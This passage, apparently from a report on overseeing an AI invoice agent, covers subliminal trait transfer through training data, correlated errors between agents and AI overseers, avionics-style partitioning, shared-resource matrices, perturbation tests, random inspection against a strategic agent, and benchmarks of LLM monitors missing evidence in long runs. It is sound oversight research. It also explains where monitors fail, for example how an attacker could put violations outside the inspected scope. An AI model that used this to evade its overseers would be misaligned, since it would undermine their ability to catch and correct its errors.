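When GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to more than 60%. Nothing in the numbers referred to owls, so a reader would have had no reason to remove any of them. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to the model's weights rather than a message any reader could decode.

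Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in the open models they tested. LoRA is a common, cheap way to train a model by adding a small set of adjustable weights, and its "rank" controls how many there are. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the results were as follows:

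| LoRA rank | Instructions in the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | same as in training | 1.0% |
| 32 | same as in training | 50.4% |
| 32 | none | 12.9% |
| 256 | same as in training | 22.0% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights. There was no effect at any rank for some animals, such as dolphins, or in Llama 3.1. The researchers conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. They could not check whether the same applies to OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the details of its training service.

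This makes an accidental transfer less likely, but an overseer can't rule it out. A company that customizes an invoice agent may well use LoRA, and may give the agent the same standing instructions in training and in use. The effect was strongest under those conditions. An overseer who tests the agent with different instructions could miss it.

For example, a company might train the model in version 3 on practice data written by another copy of the same model, one that favored Birch. The new model might then choose Birch more often when an invoice is unclear, which would violate the strong property but not the weak one. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real business data. The best precautions are to record which model generated each set of training data, use a teacher from a different base model, and test the trained agent with the instructions it will be given in deployment.

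### An overseer that makes the same mistakes

Shared training also matters when a second model checks the agent's work. Suppose the agent and an automated overseer each pick the wrong vendor for 20 of every 1,000 invoices. The overseer picks a vendor separately and raises an alarm if its choice differs from the agent's.

If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.4 invoices per 1,000, so the overseer will catch nearly every error. If the overseer is the same model with the same context, it may repeat all 20 mistakes and catch none. For two different models, the result depends on how often they are wrong on the same invoice and choose the same wrong vendor.

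*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on multiple-choice tests and found that pairs of models often chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. When both were wrong, two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time, and a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection did so 99.87% of the time. Choosing an overseer from a different company is therefore not enough to make its mistakes independent of the agent's.

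More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

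If the invoice agent and its overseer both get the same 10 invoices in every 1,000 wrong, and choose the same wrong vendor on 87% of those, the overseer will miss about 9 of the agent's 20 errors. That is more than 20 times as many as it would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. The 10 is an assumption, and the company would have to measure the real overlap on its own invoices.

These studies tested models on answering questions, and checking an answer may be easier. A model with different instructions or more information might also catch an error that it would have made itself. But an overseer can't assume that a model will catch such errors without testing it on cases where the agent is known to have failed.

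Shared errors matter most for properties that require judgment, such as whether the agent chose the vendor named in an unclear invoice. They don't matter when ordinary code can do the check, as with the weak property. For the strong property, a better second check uses evidence that neither model produced, such as a purchase order that lists the vendor's ID. A clerk can then review the invoices where the agent's choice doesn't match the purchase order.

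## Checking that a narrowed scope is safe

Any list of couplings may be incomplete, so an overseer who leaves material uninspected needs evidence that it doesn't matter. Aircraft and car engineers already have to provide this kind of evidence because they often run critical and less critical software on the same computer.

### Separation in aircraft and cars

Older airliners gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. This was expensive, but faults rarely spread because the functions shared so little. Newer aircraft run several functions on one computer and use partitioning, meaning hardware and software barriers, to keep them apart. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that if a fault in a minor program could affect the autopilot, the minor program has to be tested to the autopilot's standard. With good partitioning, each program only has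 to meet its own standard. Similarly, until someone shows that the calendar can't affect payments, the overseer has to inspect the calendar as carefully as the invoice.

DO-297 (ED-124 in Europe) is the main guidance for computers that several aircraft functions share. In *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), its advice on using DO-297, the European aviation regulator EASA asks developers to show that the functions are as isolated as they would be on separate computers, even when hardware fails or a program has a design error. Developers who can show this may test each program separately and add a new one without retesting all the others.

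DO-178C, the standard for the software itself, also requires evidence about couplings. It defines data coupling as a component's dependence on data it doesn't exclusively control, and control coupling as one component's influence on another's execution. According to EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memorandum without legal force, the aim is to show that components affect each other in the ways the designer intended and no others. The previous version only required developers to confirm the couplings, but DO-178C requires tests that exercise them. EASA also asks for a written reason for any coupling the tests miss. For the invoice agent, this would mean running a test in which a change to the vendor table changes the account paid.

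Using a product designed for isolation isn't enough. ARINC 653 is a standard for operating systems that partition aircraft software. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, quotes a warning in the standard that compliance does not guarantee robust partitioning.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the term "freedom from interference" to mean that no failure can spread from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. Developers have to consider interference through memory, timing and exchanged information. Freedom from interference is closer to what an overseer needs than complete isolation, because it allows effects that can't violate the requirement. In version 3 of the invoice agent, for example, the notes file can change the vendor id but can't make the weak property fail.

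These standards were written for conventional software with fixed configurations. An overseer can ask for similar evidence about an agent's harness, tools and files, but no partition separates two documents in the same model's context.

### A matrix of shared resources

Rushby writes in *Partitioning and Protection* that "shared resources are the channels for interaction", so listing everything that components share is a good way to look for missing couplings. Kemmerer described a systematic way to do this in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* in 1983. He was looking for covert channels, which let programs pass information through things not meant to hold data, such as file locks.

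Kemmerer's matrix has a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation. An R in a cell means the operation refers to the attribute, and an M means the operation modifies it. A file may need several rows, because a program may be able to tell whether the file is locked without being able to read it.

His example is a small system in which programs open, lock, read and write files. Suppose one program may only read a file and another may only write to it. The first program can send a signal by opening the file, because the second program's attempt to lock it will then fail. The matrix helps find this channel because opening a file modifies the list of programs using it, and locking checks the same list.

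An overseer can use the agent's components, rather than operations, as columns. Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent runs alongside the second agent, which updates the vendor table from the notes each night, and a monthly report, which locks that table while it runs. An R in parentheses marks an indirect reference by the payment code, explained below.

| Resource | Extraction code | Payment code | Note keeper | Table updater | Monthly report |
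|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice text | R | (R) | | | |
| Vendor id | M | R | | | |
| Vendor table: contents | | R | | R, M | R |
| Vendor table: lock | | R | | | M |
| Notes file | | (R) | R, M | R | |
| Chat message | | (R) | R | | |
| Calendar | | (R) | | | R |
| Account paid | | M | | | |

If a component reads something that another component modifies, it may indirectly depend on everything the other component reads. Kemmerer adds an R for each of these indirect references and repeats the process until there are no more to add. The notes and the chat message reach the payment code through the table updater. The calendar reaches it through the monthly report, which reads the calendar for the date the month ends and then locks the table. The payment code therefore depends, directly or indirectly, on every resource above the last row.

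This is the same calculation as the backward search for a cone of influence, except that the overseer asks about every component that shares a resource with the agent, including those that seem unrelated to payments.

The overseer must then judge whether each indirect reference matters. The notes and the chat message belong in the scope if the overseer relies on the table being genuine. The calendar can affect a payment only through the lock, so it matters only if the property includes a deadline.

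Each blank cell is a claim that someone has to verify, preferably from the code and access permissions. Kemmerer says his method increases confidence but doesn't guarantee finding every channel. When he analyzed a formal specification of his example instead of an English description, he found an attribute missing from the first matrix. If a component contains a language model, the safe choice is an R for everything in its context and an M for everything its tools can write to.

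### Changing everything outside the scope

A perturbation test can reveal paths that are missing from the matrix. The overseer changes the excluded items and checks whether the variables in the property change too. The test covers the whole set of exclusions at once and replaces their contents as well as removing them, unlike deletion tests, which are used to find items that might be safe to exclude.

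Suppose the overseer wants to check the isolated form of version 3, in which the calendar, old notes and chat message should never reach the model that chooses the vendor:

1. Save everything in the scope, including the invoice, the vendor table and the model's settings, so that every run starts from the same state.
2. Run each invoice several times without changes, to see how much the vendor id and the account paid vary by chance.
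3. Replace all the excluded items at once. Try contents from other days, empty files, very long files and text that contradicts the invoice, such as a note that Birch handles Alder's billing.
4. Compare the vendor ids and accounts with those from step 2.
5. Change the vendor named in the invoice and check that the test detects the difference.

Step 5 guards against a faulty test, such as one that compares the wrong field in the log and so never finds a change. The overseer could also temporarily connect the notes to the model to check that the test would detect such a connection.

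It is important to compare the variables as well as check whether the property holds. If new notes cause the agent to pay Birch instead of Alder, the weak property still holds even though the notes aren't isolated.

A single unexplained change is enough to reject the scope for code that should always give the same result. A language model's results can vary between runs, so the overseer has to compare rates instead. Suppose the model wrongly chooses Birch in 10 of 500 runs with the original notes and in 30 of 500 with the new ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons, so the notes probably affect the model's choice.

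The test also has to run long enough for slow effects to appear. With the nightly table updater, a false note on Monday can't affect a payment until Tuesday, so a test that ends on Monday will miss the effect. The overseer should check the log to confirm that the updater ran during the test. Even then, if none of the n changes tested has an effect, the result supports only an upper limit of about 3/n on how often similar changes matter.

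### Reading a random sample

A perturbation test uses contents that the overseer made up or chose. The overseer can also read a random sample of the excluded material to see what it contained in real runs.

Suppose the overseer reads each excluded item with a probability of 5%, choosing items independently. If k excluded items contain violations, the chance of reading at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

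| Items with a violation | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if the overseer recognizes only half the violations read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

Random inspection is therefore good at finding common problems but likely to miss a single serious one. The figures also assume the violations are in separate items. If all 60 are in one notes file that the overseer either reads in full or skips, the chance of finding any is still 5%. Sampling individual notes is better than sampling whole files.

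An overseer has more than one chance to find a planted note that stays in the file. But at a 5% chance of finding it each day, the overseer needs 59 days to reach a 95% chance, and by then the agent may have paid several invoices to the wrong account.

The overseer should look for anything that could have affected the property, such as bank details in a note, and check whether anything in the scope could have received it. If so, the scope is wrong, so correcting the note isn't enough.

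### An agent that knows what the overseer reads

Random inspection has another advantage if the agent might act strategically. Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector can't check everything and another party may gain by breaking a rule. If the inspector always checks the same places, a party that knows this can break the rule somewhere else without risk. The inspector usually does better by choosing some places at random.

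Suppose that breaking the rule brings a gain of G if the inspector misses it and a loss of L if the inspector finds it. If the chance of being found is p, the expected result is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + L). At p = 5%, the loss L has to be at least 19 times the gain G. The inspector should therefore check more often where there is more to gain.

An agent's overseer can read every item in the scope and a random selection of the rest. The overseer should make the selection after the run ends and keep it where the agent can't see or influence it. The calculation assumes that the agent weighs gains against losses, which a language model may not do. But random selection doesn't rely on deterrence, because the chance of reading a given item is the same whatever the agent expects.

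If the excluded material can't affect the property being checked, knowing what overseers will inspect doesn't help the agent violate that property. Inspecting some of the excluded material at random is still useful as a check on the evidence that it can't affect the property.

### Changes that make a scope invalid

Aircraft developers have to specify the conditions under which their evidence applies. EASA calls the full list of conditions for using a shared computer its usage domain. If a developer changes an approved component, EASA expects an analysis of what the change could affect, followed by new tests where necessary. An overseer can attach a similar list to a scope:

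| Change | What the overseer has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool or tool description | Add what the tool can read and write to the matrix, and repeat the tests of any model that sees the description |
| A new model version | Repeat every test that depended on the model's behavior |
| A new writer to a shared file | Look for new indirect references in the matrix |
| A new permission, or memory that lasts between runs | Update the matrix and look for new paths |
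| An update to the harness or server | Check that isolation and logging still work, then repeat the perturbation tests |
| A changed property | Repeat the backward search from the new property's variables |

A changed property is easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. For example, if the company starts requiring payment by the due date, the calendar and the lock on the table become relevant.

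Software can detect many of these changes by comparing the agent's current code, tool descriptions, model version and permissions with a record of those the overseer approved. If anything differs, the overseer goes back to the wider scope until someone reviews the change.

This work may take more time than it saves if the agent changes often. Suppose it takes eight hours to work out and test a scope that saves 20 minutes of reading a day. The overseer saves time overall only if the scope stays valid for more than 24 days.

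### How much code an auditor can skip

The best example of a dependency-based scope for human readers comes from computer security. *Security Slicing for Auditing Common Injection Vulnerabilities*, by Thomé, Shar and colleagues, presents a tool that helps auditors find places where text from a user could change a database query or a similar command. For each sensitive operation, the tool finds the code that depends on user input and can also affect the operation. It then leaves out code that it classifies as irrelevant or safe, along with some vulnerabilities that it can fix automatically.

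They tested it on nine web applications with about 153,000 lines of code and 154 sensitive operations. Only 39 of the operations still needed an auditor's attention. The size of the dependency graph shows how much each stage removed:

| | Nodes in the graph | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All the code | 571,730 | 100% |
| Code between user input and a sensitive operation | 23,714 | 4% |
| Code left for the auditor | 5,773 | 1% |

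Most of the narrowing came from ordinary dependency analysis, and the extra filters removed about three quarters of what remained. The filters helped less in a small login service, where they removed only 6% of the nodes and all four operations still needed an audit.

Thomé and colleagues read all 39 final slices and the 154 larger ones and found that the filters had removed nothing relevant. They also discovered a previously unreported vulnerability. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were checking a tool they had designed themselves. They compared the final slices only with the larger ones, so they could have overlooked code that was missing from both. The tool also relies on 50 library functions being correct. No independent auditors took part, so the study shows how much less there was to read but not whether auditors would find more vulnerabilities.

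### What monitors find in long runs

Giving overseers less to read would be especially valuable if they miss more in long runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, using language models as the overseers. Part of their benchmark, AgentMonBench, uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The overseer sees only what happened before the objection, and must identify the decision the user most needs to confirm and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

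With the original log, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. For the three models analyzed by session length, this rate averaged 66.7% in the shortest third of the sessions and 42.2% in the longest third. A typical session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens, close to the average for an agent run in *Interlock*.

Sun and colleagues also organized each log into a graph that groups related requests, actions and responses. This raised the average for the longest sessions to 53.0%. They then added sessions in which the agent had done nothing the user needed to know about, to measure false alarms:

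| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged, log / graph | False alarms, log / graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 94% | 88% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 58% | 40% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 54% | 36% / 16% |

Luna caught the most real problems, but only because it flagged nearly everything. The graph helped all three monitors, and with it GLM-5.3 raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

However, the graph shows how events are related but doesn't prove that any of them are irrelevant. In another part of the benchmark, monitors had to find important behavior in a program's code that its requirements didn't mention. GLM-5.3 missed 273 of these behaviors, and in 71 cases (26%) it had never seen the necessary code, because it hadn't chosen the right file or the graph view had left the code out. In the coding sessions, by contrast, the monitors had the relevant events in front of them every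 time they failed. A good scope can't rule out that kind of mistake, although removing distractions might make it less common.

The results by length don't show how much a narrower scope would help, because the short and long sessions were different tasks. But suppose that narrowing a long run raised the detection rate from 42.2% to 66.7%. The overseer would find more violations overall as long as fewer than 37% of all violations were detectable only from the excluded material. Even an imperfect scope could therefore be worthwhile for ordinary mistakes, but it would be much riskier against an attacker, who could put every violation outside the scope.

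Neither study measured how many violations human reviewers find in the same agent runs with and without a dependency-based scope. Researchers could plant violations in some runs, then give one group of reviewers the full record and another group only the material in scope. They would need about 170 reviews of runs with violations in each group to reliably distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 65% rate. Some violations should depend on excluded material, since those are the ones narrowing could cause reviewers to miss.
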